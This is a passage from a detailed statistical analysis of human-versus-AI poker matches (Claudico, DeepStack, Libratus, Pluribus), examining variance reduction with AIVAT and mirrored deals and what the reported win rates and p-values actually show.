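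The bad guesses did not shift the averages noticeably. The agent's true win rate against the random opponent was 0.694 chips per hand. The raw average was 0.717, and the three AIVAT averages ranged from 0.687 to 0.696, all within about 1.3 standard errors of that rate.

Each test in heads-up no-limit hold'em used a million hands. A weak approximation of an equilibrium played against itself in one test and against a much stronger program in the other. The values came from the weak strategy in both tests.

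| Scoring method | Standard deviation in self-play (chips) | Variance ratio | Standard deviation against the stronger program (chips) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 25.96 | 1 | 26.31 | 1 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 1.5 | 21.55 | 1.5 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 2.6 | 16.05 | 2.7 |
| AIVAT, weak program's strategy known | 8.10 | 10 | 8.30 | 10 |

These figures are in chips, not big blinds. In a preprint of the paper, Burch and colleagues give the big blind as 2 chips and each stack as 200, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* also describes the game as having 100 BB stacks. The raw standard deviation was therefore about 13 BB. The 26 BB quoted earlier for programs with 200 BB stacks is double the correct figure because it counts each chip as a big blind. A match like this one would need about 260,000 hands, not 1.04 million, for a 95% half-width of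 50 mbb/hand. The estimate of 24 BB for DeepStack's match comes from separate data and is unaffected.

Converted to mbb/hand, the weak program's raw result against the stronger one was −50 ± 26 (95% interval), and the AIVAT estimate was −55 ± 8. AIVAT would have needed only a tenth of the million hands to match the raw result's interval of about ±26.

Burch and colleagues used only one player's strategy in these matches because no-limit hold'em has too many card combinations. Before the flop, a scorer who knew both strategies would have to average over about 1.6 million ways to deal two cards to each player. If the scorer knows only one strategy, the opponent's cards stay fixed and only 1,225 holdings remain.

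### Why the value function decides the gain

As in the earlier toy game with one random card, a correction leaves only the error in the guess. The remaining noise from a choice therefore depends on how much the errors vary between the alternatives.

On the turn in the king-queen hand, a bet was worth 400 chips and a check 330, so without a correction the agent's choice would move the score by 70 chips. If the value function overestimates both by 50 chips, the correction still works perfectly because the errors cancel. If it overestimates only the bet by 50 chips, the two corrected scores differ by 50 chips, so the correction achieves little. A value function can therefore be badly wrong about a hand's value and still remove most of the luck, as long as it gets the differences between the alternatives right.

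Errors can also add up over a hand. Li and colleagues proved that if no guess is off by more than Δ and a hand has at most *K* corrections, the hand's score differs by at most 2*K*Δ from the score with perfect guesses. With ten corrections and guesses accurate to 0.1 BB, the difference is at most 2 BB, and it should usually be much smaller because the errors partly cancel.

Li and colleagues also compared value functions on the same simulated Leduc hands. The raw standard deviation was 3.97 chips. It fell to 1.80 with values based on a wrong model of the opponent and to 1.40 with exact values, which reduced the variance by factors of about 5 and 8. Their version of AIVAT corrects for each choice but doesn't average over the agent's possible cards, so the opponent's choices still added a lot of noise even when the values were exact.

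The value function was probably the main limitation in the no-limit tests. Burch and colleagues calculated it from a very small model of the game that distinguished 8 million decision situations and treated most combinations of cards as identical. When the model gave two different turn cards the same value, the scorer couldn't correct for the difference between them. With these values, even MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by only 18%, compared with 23% when White and Bowling used values learned from old hands.

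The coarse model may also explain why AIVAT worked about equally well in the two no-limit matches, even though the values fitted the players' strategies only in self-play. If most of the error came from treating different cards as the same, changing the opponent would have made little difference, provided the new opponent also played sensibly.

AIVAT reduces variance much more when its value estimates are better. It reduced the standard deviation by 68% with the small model and by 85% in the DeepStack match, where DeepStack's own calculations supplied the values. Variance therefore fell by a factor of about 10 with the small model and 44 in the DeepStack match. Li and colleagues later found a median factor of 54 in 15 sets of no-limit hands played by language-model agents.

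## The heads-up matches: Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus

Between 2015 and 2017, three programs played professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em, with both stacks reset to 200 big blinds after every hand. Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico and Libratus, and reduced the effect of luck by dealing mirrored cards to pairs of players. A group led by the University of Alberta built DeepStack and scored its hands with AIVAT.

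### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Claudico played four heads-up specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from April 24 to May 8, 2015. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) is an account of the match by one of the program's three developers. Each player played 20,000 hands. Polk and Les formed one mirrored pair and Kim and Li the other, with the members of each pair in different rooms.

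The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 7,327 BB over 80,000 hands, or 92 mbb/hand. This is nearly twice what a professional hopes to win, yet the university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a statistical tie. According to Card Player, Tuomas Sandholm, who directed the project, said that even a tie with such strong players was a tremendous achievement. Ganzfried calls the result a "relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

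The significance of the humans' lead depends on how large a lead luck alone could produce. The total amount bet has no direct bearing on it, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Computer fails to beat humans in Carnegie Mellon poker faceoff* explained the tie by pointing out that the players had bet $170 million in total, which made the lead look tiny. Ganzfried's two levels allow an estimate of the effect of luck. If his tests were two-tailed, the lead was between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error was 47 to 56 mbb/hand, or about 370,000 to 450,000 chips over the match.

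The 95% interval for Claudico's true win rate then ran from roughly −190 mbb/hand to somewhere between 0 and +18. The word "tie" describes this result poorly because it suggests evidence that the two sides were about equal. After the match, there was a small chance that Claudico was as good as its opponents and a much larger chance that it was clearly worse. *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros* reports that Sandholm still used the term in 2017, but added that the AI was certainly not better.

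Whether the loss is significant also depends on the choice of test. A one-tailed test would halve the p-value to between 0.025 and 0.05, making the loss significant. Brown and Sandholm later used a one-tailed test for Pluribus. Researchers should not pick the test after seeing the result, but a verdict that depends on this choice is a weak basis for calling a match either a tie or a rout.

The match was also too short to reliably detect anything but a large difference. With a standard error of about 50 mbb/hand, the players needed a true edge of about 140 mbb/hand to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

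Poker players often accept far weaker evidence. Ganzfried mentions two well-known challenge matches of 15,000 hands each, in which Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb/hand and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247. If the per-hand standard deviation were 24 BB, as in DeepStack's raw results, the standard error of each match would be about 196 mbb/hand, and neither win would be close to statistically significant.

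Claudico's results against individual players were noisier still. The Robot Report gives Li a profit of 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Li's profit was 265 mbb/hand and Kim's was 35, but they were partners who held opposite cards. Combining the partners' results gives 150 mbb/hand for Kim and Li and 33 for Polk and Les. Even that gap is only a little over one standard error, so we can't tell from the match which pair played better.

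### DeepStack against 33 professionals

DeepStack's opponents played online between November 7 and December 12, 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them, and Moravčík and colleagues accepted only people who described themselves as professional poker players. The 33 players came from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands and could play up to four games at once. The top three finishers by AIVAT score won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

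Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline, and the total across all players was 44,852 hands. DeepStack's raw result was +492 ± 220 mbb/hand and its AIVAT result was +486 ± 40 (both 95% intervals). Burch and colleagues credit AIVAT with enabling the first statistically significant win by an AI over professionals in no-limit hold'em. However, the raw result was already more than four standard errors above zero, so AIVAT wasn't needed to show that DeepStack beat the group as a whole.

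It made a much bigger difference to the individual matches. The last column gives the variance ratio, calculated from the widths of the two intervals.

| Player | DeepStack's AIVAT result (mbb/hand) | DeepStack's raw result (mbb/hand) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 | 23 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | 126 ± 103 | −65 ± 648 | 40 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 139 ± 97 | 174 ± 667 | 47 |
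| Ivan Shabalin | 170 ± 99 | 153 ± 633 | 41 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 207 ± 87 | 160 ± 576 | 44 |
| Phil Laak | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 | 22 |
| Kaishi Sun | 363 ± 116 | 5 ± 729 | 39 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | 411 ± 138 | −87 ± 753 | 30 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 618 ± 212 | 1,096 ± 962 | 21 |
| Pol Dmit | 1,008 ± 156 | 883 ± 793 | 26 |
| Muskan Sethi | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 31 |

On raw results, DeepStack beat four of these players by a statistically significant margin and trailed three. With AIVAT, it was ahead of all 11, and significantly ahead of ten. Testing 11 players separately raises the chance of a fluke, but all ten wins remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for repeated tests.

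The scoring method also affected who won prize money. Lesnoy had the second-best raw result among the finishers but ranked eighth under AIVAT. If the prizes had been based on chips won, Lesnoy would have received $2,500 instead of nothing.

### 44 times fewer hands, or 30?

Burch and colleagues say that AIVAT cut the standard deviation in this match by 85%, so the same conclusion needed 44 times fewer hands (1/0.15² ≈ 44). But the intervals they publish for the whole match imply a smaller gain. The raw interval is 220/40 = 5.5 times as wide as the corrected one, which means an 82% cut in the standard deviation and about 30 times fewer hands.

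Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any corrected interval from ±39.5 to ±40.5 gives a ratio between 29 and 31. Among the players who finished, the median ratio was 31, and only the matches against Schaumann and Shrimankar reached 44. A factor of 30 therefore summarizes the match better.

The discrepancy between 82% and 85% changes the equivalent number of raw hands by several hundred thousand. With a factor of 30, DeepStack's 44,852 corrected hands were as informative as about 1.4 million raw ones, while a factor of 44 would have made them equivalent to 2 million.

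### The players who stopped early

The 22 players who didn't finish contributed 11,852 hands. DeepStack won 394 mbb/hand from the finishers and about 742 from the others, a figure calculated from the published table. A player who folds every hand loses almost exactly that much. Some of the 22 may have quit because they were losing, and others may never have taken the match seriously. There were only three prizes, so anyone well behind had little financial reason to continue or to play carefully.

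The overall figure of 486 is therefore an average over a particular mix of players, weighted by how long each stayed. A different rate of quitting would have changed it by far more than ±40.

A full match of 3,000 hands also took a fair amount of work. According to Moravčík and colleagues, the players averaged 37 seconds of thinking time per hand, which comes to about 31 hours. Players with several games open at once would have finished sooner. Burch and colleagues, however, write that DeepStack got significant results against individuals after only a few hours of play.

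### Twenty-eight freezeouts

DeepStack also played 28 exhibition matches as freezeouts, in which stacks carry over from hand to hand until one player has all the chips. Each match therefore has only one result, a win or a loss. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. Burch and colleagues give its raw winning probability as 0.5 ± 0.2.

Applying AIVAT required a value function that estimates the chance of winning the match instead of the chips won in a hand. A player's share of all the chips in play served as that estimate. Suppose both players start with 20,000 chips and DeepStack wins 4,000 in a hand, which raises its share from 50% to 60%. If AIVAT attributes 3,000 of those chips to lucky cards, it subtracts 3,000/40,000, or 0.075, from DeepStack's score for the match.

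The corrected winning probability was 0.59 ± 0.018, clearly above one half. This is consistent with the even score, because a player with a 59% chance of winning each match wins 14 or fewer out of 28 about 22% of the time.

Getting an interval of ±0.018 by counting wins would take nearly 3,000 freezeouts, so AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of roughly 100. An estimate of spread from 28 matches can easily be off by a quarter, so the true factor could be between about 60 and 170.

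### Libratus and its margin of 147

Libratus played its match at the same casino from January 11 to 30, 2017. Kim and Les returned, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou replaced Polk and Li. The match lasted 120,000 hands, 50% more than Claudico's.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report a win rate of 147 mbb/hand. Their p-value, 0.0002, assumes that the hands are independent and identically distributed. The university gave the margin as $1,766,250 in play money. At blinds of $50 and $100, this is 17,662.5 big blinds over 120,000 hands, or 147.2 mbb/hand, which agrees with the paper's figure.

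The standard error can be estimated from Libratus's win rate of 147 mbb/hand and the p-value of 0.0002. It was about 41 mbb/hand if the test was one-tailed (3.54 standard errors) and about 40 if it was two-tailed (3.72 standard errors). *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) lists the result as 147 with a standard error of 39, which fits a two-tailed test. A standard error of 39 also fits Brown's comment after the match that Libratus had needed to win by 77 mbb/hand for significance, because 1.96 × 39 is about 76.

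A standard error of 39 over 120,000 hands implies a per-hand standard deviation of 13.5 BB. That number is an inference, since nobody published it. Claudico's match gives a similar one of 13 to 16 BB, and both are far below the 24 BB in DeepStack's raw results.

Mirrored deals probably explain much of the gap. In Davidson's no-limit matches with pairs of professionals, duplicate play reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.8, which would lower a standard deviation of 24 BB to 18. Differences between the players may explain the rest. DeepStack's raw standard deviation was only 16 BB against Sturc, and strong specialists may have played fewer huge pots than DeepStack's weaker opponents did. If the organisers split all-in pots according to each player's chance of winning, that would also have lowered the standard deviation.

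| | Claudico | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Opponents | 4 specialists | 33 professionals | 4 specialists |
| Main protection against luck | mirrored deals | AIVAT | mirrored deals |
| Program's win rate (mbb/hand) | −92 | +486 | +147 |
| Standard error (mbb/hand) | 47–56 (inferred) | 20 | 39 |
| Per-hand standard deviation after correction (inferred) | 13–16 BB | 4.3 BB | 13.5 BB |

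With corrections as good as DeepStack's, the Libratus match could have reached the same standard error in about 12,000 hands. At 6,000 hands a day, that would have taken two days instead of 20. Kim and Sandholm use this match as their example of how expensive it is to get a significant result without a low-variance scoring method.

### Did Libratus beat each player?

Brown and Sandholm add that Libratus beat each of the four humans individually, which is true of the chip totals. *In major AI win* gives each player's losses, and the win rates below assume 30,000 hands per player.

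| Player | Chips lost to Libratus | Libratus's win rate (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 |
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 |

The statistical evidence is much weaker for some of the matches. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard error of 78 for the result against Kim, so the 95% interval runs from about −124 to +182, which is too wide to show who was better.

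Even 78 is probably too low. Mirrored deals cancel luck only when partners' results are added together, but 78 is exactly twice the standard error for the whole team, which assumes that each player's own results benefited fully from the mirroring. If partners' results had a correlation of −0.44, as in Davidson's matches, the standard error for one player would be about 104 mbb/hand. Les's loss, at 2.8 standard errors, would then be significant, but Chou's, at 1.7, would not.

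Kim later lost to another program, ReBeL from Facebook AI Research, by 165 mbb/hand with a standard error of 69. That match had only 7,500 hands, a quarter as many as Kim played against Libratus, but Brown and colleagues scored it with AIVAT, and the result was significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

### Can the hands count as independent?

All these standard errors rest on the assumption that hands are independent and identically distributed. Independent means that one hand's result carries no information about another's. Identically distributed means that every hand has the same true win rate and the same spread of possible results. The Libratus match violated both conditions, but this affects the p-value less than it might seem.

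The mirrored deals are the least worrying violation because, as in any duplicate match, treating the two results from one deal as independent usually overstates the uncertainty. If Brown and Sandholm did this, their win was more statistically significant than they reported.

Both sides also changed their play during the match. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals studied together throughout the event. Libratus's developers had prepared strategies for a limited set of bet sizes early in a hand, and the program rounded any other bet to one of these. After each day's play, it picked about three sizes that the humans had used often and that were far from any in its set, then computed proper responses to them overnight.

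Brown and Sandholm argue in a note that, because both sides adapted, treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate". They present the confidence figures as a way to give some intuition for the variance. This is an odd defence, since two sets of changes don't add up to no change. A better one is available. Let μ*ᵢ* be Libratus's true win rate on deal *i*, given everything that both sides have learned by then, and let *eᵢ* be the luck, meaning the difference between the actual result and μ*ᵢ*. Then

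average result = average of μ*ᵢ* + average of *eᵢ*

Because the cards are freshly shuffled for each deal, *eᵢ* averages zero whatever happened earlier, and the luck on one deal is uncorrelated with the luck on any other. The variances of the luck terms therefore add as they would for independent hands, so the usual standard error remains about right even though μ*ᵢ* keeps changing.

But the win rate of 147 is an average over 20 days in which different versions of Libratus played humans who were also learning. It isn't the win rate of the version that started the match or of the one that finished it. DeepStack's win rate is easier to interpret in this respect because its strategy stayed fixed.

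Claudico's match had the same complication. Crowe (2015) reported in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. That was a win rate of 149 mbb/hand, which was probably close to or above the threshold for statistical significance. Over the remaining hands, they won only 28 mbb/hand.

Ganzfried writes that partway through the match, the developers stopped Claudico from making very large bets on the river because they thought it was choosing poor hands to bluff with. The recovery is only weak evidence that this change helped, since the difference between the two parts of the match is only a little over one standard error. Kim also told Ganzfried afterwards that Claudico had been making a profit on those bets.

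Independence would fail in a more damaging way if luck affected how well people played. A tired player who loses a huge pot to an unlucky card may play badly for the next hour, which players call tilt. Bad luck would then also lower the player's true win rate, and results could vary more between repeats of the match than the standard error suggests. But tilt would have to raise the standard error from 39 to 75 mbb/hand, making the variance 3.7 times as large, for Libratus's win to become statistically insignificant. That seems unlikely among experienced professionals.

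The researchers could have checked by treating each day as one observation, much as Littman and Zinkevich did with whole matches between programs. The spread of the 20 daily results would reflect any dependence between hands played on the same day. But the results would also have varied widely. With a standard error of about 174 mbb/hand for 6,000 hands, Libratus should have lost on roughly one day in five even if its true win rate was always 147 mbb/hand.

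### From these opponents to professionals in general

The most serious limit on the p-value is the number of opponents. The standard error measures how much the result would vary if the same people played more hands, but not how much it would change if the organisers had invited someone else.

Treating each player as one observation gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. Libratus's four win rates average 147, with a standard deviation of 114. With so few players, the 95% interval is ±182, or −35 to +329, which includes zero. This interval is too wide, because the luck of the mirrored cards increases the differences between partners' win rates but cancels in the average. Still, the p-value of 0.0002 applies only to Les, Chou, McAulay and Kim, and the evidence about other specialists is much weaker.

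The same calculation for the 11 players who finished against DeepStack gives 394 ± 230 mbb/hand, compared with about ±41 when it includes only the luck in the hands. DeepStack's advantage over this kind of player is still significant. But these players volunteered and then chose to finish, so they are hardly a random sample of professionals.

The two research groups disagreed over which opponents should count. In their 2017 paper *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe the program's opponents as top-10 specialists and call Libratus the first and so far only AI to beat top professionals at this game. In their *Science* paper, they say that DeepStack beat professionals who don't specialise in heads-up play. They also point out that nobody had shown DeepStack to be better than earlier leading programs, whereas Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the previous champion, by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand.

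Burch and colleagues call DeepStack the first poker AI to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, and its match did come before Libratus's. They stress that DeepStack's results against individual players were statistically significant, while Libratus needed nearly three weeks to reach significance against its four opponents combined. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that Libratus's opponents were heads-up specialists. Their case for DeepStack also relies on Lisý and Bowling's attack, which beat several earlier programs heavily but failed against DeepStack.

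These claims are compatible, because one concerns professionals and the other the best specialists. Carnegie Mellon has the stronger argument about the quality of the opposition. Sethi and Dmit each lost over 1,000 mbb/hand to DeepStack, more than they would have lost by folding every hand, so at least some of its opponents were too weak for the match. Others were much stronger, and the five best finishers lost an average of 142 mbb/hand, close to what Libratus won from its specialists, although picking the five best afterwards makes them look better than they were.

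Libratus's opponents had stronger credentials, but there is no official ranking. Ganzfried cites a list that Polk posted before the Claudico match, with Polk first, Kim second, Li third and Les apparently in the top ten. He calls such lists largely subjective, though they are based partly on who has beaten whom and who refuses to play whom.

By that list, Libratus faced the second-best player in the world but not the first or third. Those two, Polk and Li, had won all of the humans' net profit against Claudico, while Kim and Les together had lost about 10,000 chips to it. Much of that difference could be luck. Kim and Les lost 966,000 chips to Libratus, so Libratus was very probably stronger than Claudico. More hands against the same four players could not have shown how Polk and Li would have done against Libratus.

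## The Pluribus experiments

Two years after Libratus, Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program that Carnegie Mellon University developed with Facebook AI, at six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus beat elite professionals in two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In the better-known experiment, Pluribus lost chips, so the claim that it won depends entirely on AIVAT.

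A poker program is harder to test against more players. Brown, quoted in *Pluribus*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer gwern, explains that the program is involved in fewer hands and that the organisers have to coordinate more professionals' schedules.

### Five professionals and one program

Thirteen professionals took part, including all four of Libratus's opponents, and each had won at least $1 million at poker. On each of 12 days, five of them played online with Pluribus in the sixth seat, usually for four hours. Brown and Sandholm asked them to play four tables at once, which gave about 180 hands an hour. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits without knowing who it was. Everyone knew which player was Pluribus.

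The professionals shared $50,000. Each earned

$(1 + 0.005*X*) per hand

where *X* was the player's corrected win rate in mbb/hand, limited to between −120 and +120. Pay therefore ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand. Within those limits, winning one more big blind was worth $5, however many hands the player played, so the formula imitated a cash game with a $5 big blind. Brown and Sandholm shared out any winnings or losses beyond the limits among all the players, and told them their corrected win rates only at the end.

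The limits weakened the incentive for people who played little. One professional played only 488 hands and would have reached a limit by winning or losing 59 BB, which is less than one stack. Luck still had a large effect on pay because the corrections for individual humans were weak. Another professional played 1,535 hands, and the standard error of their win rate was 230 mbb/hand. With that standard error, a break-even player would end up beyond one of the limits about 60% of the time.

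### One professional and five copies

In the other experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm used two people only because one would have taken too long to play all 10,000 hands. Each player received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Ferguson won the bonus, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are.

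With more than two players, a strategy can do well against copies of itself and badly against other strategies. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If five players follow one arrangement and a newcomer follows another, the newcomer may land next to somebody and do badly even though its strategy is no worse. Pluribus therefore couldn't have shown that it could win at a table full of humans just by beating Ferguson and Elias when the other players were its own copies.

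### Scoring a six-player hand

AIVAT needs the action probabilities of only one player, so it also works in six-player games. It corrects for every card and for each of Pluribus's choices, as in a two-player game, but not for the humans' choices.

The scorer can also average over the hands Pluribus could have held, because Pluribus computes a strategy for all its possible hands before it acts. With five opponents, there are fewer possible hands than in a heads-up game. On the river, the opponents' ten cards and the five public cards leave 37 others, which make 666 possible pairs, compared with 990 in a heads-up game.

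This averaging may not be exact. When an opponent makes a bet that Pluribus's calculations didn't include, Pluribus recalculates its strategy from the start of the betting round. Brown and Sandholm explain that it keeps its earlier action probabilities fixed only for the hand it actually holds. With different cards, it would have fixed different probabilities and might have arrived at a slightly different strategy, so the scorer's probabilities for those other cards could be slightly wrong. Any resulting bias is probably small, because the calculation fixes probabilities for only one hand out of hundreds.

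AIVAT is much less useful for scoring the humans. Suppose Pluribus folds before the flop and two professionals then play a pot of 200 BB. The pot adds no luck to Pluribus's raw result, which is already settled. But it greatly affects the professionals' results, and the scorer can correct only for the cards because nobody knows the probabilities behind the professionals' decisions.

Brown and Sandholm therefore gave the humans a simpler correction. They subtracted from each result the player's expected winnings given everyone's private cards, according to Pluribus's precomputed strategy. This left a lot of luck in the scores. The professional who played the most won 141.8 mbb/hand over 9,121 hands, with a standard error of 85.8. Pluribus's standard error was 25.0 over 10,000 hands.

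That professional's win rate was 1.65 standard errors above zero, just enough to pass a one-tailed test. But if 13 players all had true win rates of zero, the chance that at least one would pass is about even. Brown and Sandholm rightly warn against drawing conclusions about any individual player.

### Replaying the human's cards

When one human played five copies of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm knew five of the six players' strategies. They ran AIVAT separately for each copy and took the human's win rate from the copies' results with the sign reversed. They describe it as the negative of the copies' average win rate, although the human loses the total that the five copies win. This is probably loose wording. If the published figures were averages, the humans' results would have had a per-hand standard deviation of about 7 BB, which seems far too high after such a thorough correction. Both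 readings give the same p-values, because they differ only by a constant factor of five.

To remove more luck, the researchers used much the same idea as Davidson's Baseline method. They replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus, called the Control, in the human's seat, and subtracted the Control's result from the human's.

Subtracting the Control's result can also add noise, as with any control variate. If the Control's result varies as much as the human's, subtracting it reduces the noise only when their correlation is above one half, so the method works best when the human plays somewhat like Pluribus.

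Brown and Sandholm also scored a hand as zero if the human and the Control both folded in the first betting round after identical actions. The two versions of the hand are the same up to the fold, and after it only copies of Pluribus are still playing, with the same probabilities in both. Any difference between the two scores is noise that averages to zero, so removing it does not bias the result.

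### The results

The table gives Pluribus's corrected win rates. The result for Linus Loeliger's 5,000 hands comes from Facebook AI (2019) because he played them after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper. The two-tailed p-values and both p-values for Loeliger are calculated from the win rates and standard errors.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
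|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Ferguson and Elias combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

In the last four rows, the win rate is what the human lost to all five copies together.

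Pluribus's win over Ferguson was not statistically significant on its own, but Brown and Sandholm designed the experiment to measure the combined result. The gap between Ferguson and Elias was only half a standard error, so luck could easily have decided who got the $2,000 bonus. Brown and Sandholm list luck, skill and Ferguson's cautious habit of folding in unfamiliar situations as possible reasons for the gap.

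According to Facebook AI, many people consider Loeliger the best player in the world at six-player no-limit cash games. Loeliger's result has half the standard error of Ferguson's for the same number of hands, possibly because Loeliger played more like the Control. The 95% interval for Pluribus's win rate against Loeliger runs from about −15 to +25 mbb/hand. But across all three players, Pluribus was significantly ahead, winning 23 mbb/hand with a standard error of about 10.

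### How Pluribus lost chips and still came out ahead

Kim and Sandholm calculated that Pluribus's raw result in the match against five professionals was a loss of 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. Over 10,000 hands, that is 700 BB, or seven full stacks. The corrected score for the same hands is a gain of 477 BB.

The raw and corrected results can both be correct because the raw result records what happened in these hands, while the corrected result estimates what would happen on average. The corrected result of 48 mbb/hand is well within the 95% interval around the raw result, about −242 to +102. A player with a true win rate of 48 mbb/hand and this much variance would lose chips in 29% of 10,000-hand matches, and at least 70 mbb/hand in about 9%.

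The 118 mbb/hand gap between the two results is not especially surprising either. If the luck that AIVAT removed was uncorrelated with the corrected score, its standard deviation over the match was √(88² − 25²), or about 84 mbb/hand. A gap of 118 or more in either direction would then occur in about one match in six.

The individual scores that Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, weighted by hands played, add up to a gain of about 73 mbb/hand for the five humans together, and so an equal loss for Pluribus. These scores already include the correction for everyone's private cards, yet they are almost the same as the raw result, so poor starting hands explain almost none of the gap. Most of the bad luck must have come later, from the public cards, Pluribus's own random choices, and the hands it happened to hold when the pots got big.

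Public descriptions of the match blurred the distinction between Pluribus's estimated win rate and its actual results. Facebook AI wrote that, at a dollar per chip, Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand and $1,000 an hour. That fairly describes its estimated win rate, but it would have lost about $7 per hand in the hands it actually played. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown says that the program "was making a lot of money" when it sat down with humans, which gives readers little indication that the humans finished with more chips.

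Other researchers can't fully check the corrected result, because it depends on Pluribus's action probabilities and Brown and Sandholm did not release the program's code, citing the risk to commercial poker. When Kim and Sandholm corrected only for the cards, using several value functions, they got estimates between −98 and 0, with standard errors of 74 to 99. These estimates are too uncertain to contradict a true win rate of 48, but they don't support it either. Kim and Sandholm state that the 2019 results were correct, even though they use the same hands to show how a value function chosen afterwards can produce false results. Their statement isn't independent confirmation, because Sandholm co-wrote both papers.

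### Nine times fewer hands, or twelve?

Brown and Sandholm say AIVAT reduces variance by about a factor of 9 in practice, and Facebook AI says the method cut the number of hands needed roughly tenfold. The two standard errors for this match imply a slightly larger factor, (88/25)² ≈ 12. A factor of 9 would require a raw standard error of 75 rather than 88. Brown and Sandholm may have based their figure on other hands, and a few big pots can noticeably change the raw variance in a match of this length.

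With variance reduced by a factor of 12, the 10,000 corrected hands gave as much precision as about 124,000 raw hands, which would have taken roughly five months to play at the pace of the experiment instead of 12 days. With a factor of 9, they were equivalent to 90,000 raw hands, or roughly three and a half months of play.

The raw standard error implies a per-hand standard deviation of 8.8 BB, close to the 8.5 BB estimated earlier for roughly six-player online games. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation to 2.5 BB. This reduction in variance is similar to the more than tenfold saving Burch and colleagues reported for two-player no-limit, but much smaller than the factor of 30 in DeepStack's match. One likely reason is that AIVAT had to leave the choices of five humans uncorrected, compared with one in DeepStack's match.

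### How strong is the evidence?

The result against five professionals is borderline, since it is significant only in a one-tailed test, and it was sensitive to a handful of hands. The professionals played 13 more than the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm left these out, but report that they would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb/hand. With the same standard error, the one-tailed p-value would have been 0.021. Facebook AI gives the same figure, so its announcement may have included the extra hands. The two-tailed value would have been about 0.042, so the extra hands could have made the result significant in a two-tailed test too, and Brown and Sandholm were right to stick to the planned number.

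Those 13 hands must have added about 33 BB to Pluribus's corrected total. With a per-hand standard deviation of 2.5 BB, 13 hands would typically shift the total by around 9 BB in either direction. One or two of the hands probably had very large scores, so AIVAT had not completely removed the effect of rare big pots.

The experiment was also rather short for the win rate it was meant to detect. With a standard error of 25 mbb/hand, Pluribus needed an observed win rate of at least 41 to pass the one-tailed test. If its true win rate was 50, which is what a strong professional hopes for, it had a 64% chance of passing. It would have needed about 15,500 hands for an 80% chance. With a two-tailed test over 10,000 hands, its chance would have been only 52%.

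The two experiments together make a much stronger case for Pluribus than either does alone. The win rates are 1.91 and 2.19 standard errors above zero. Adding these and dividing by √2, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives 2.90, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, assuming as usual that the hands are independent. As with Libratus, though, the calculation does not account for luck in which professionals took part.

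### Did the humans find weaknesses?

Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus's relatively steady results over the 12 days show that the humans couldn't find weaknesses to exploit. This is weak evidence, because the standard error was about 35 mbb/hand for each half of the match and about 50 for the difference between the halves. If Pluribus's true win rate had fallen from 90 mbb/hand in the first half to zero in the second, the drop would probably not have been statistically significant.

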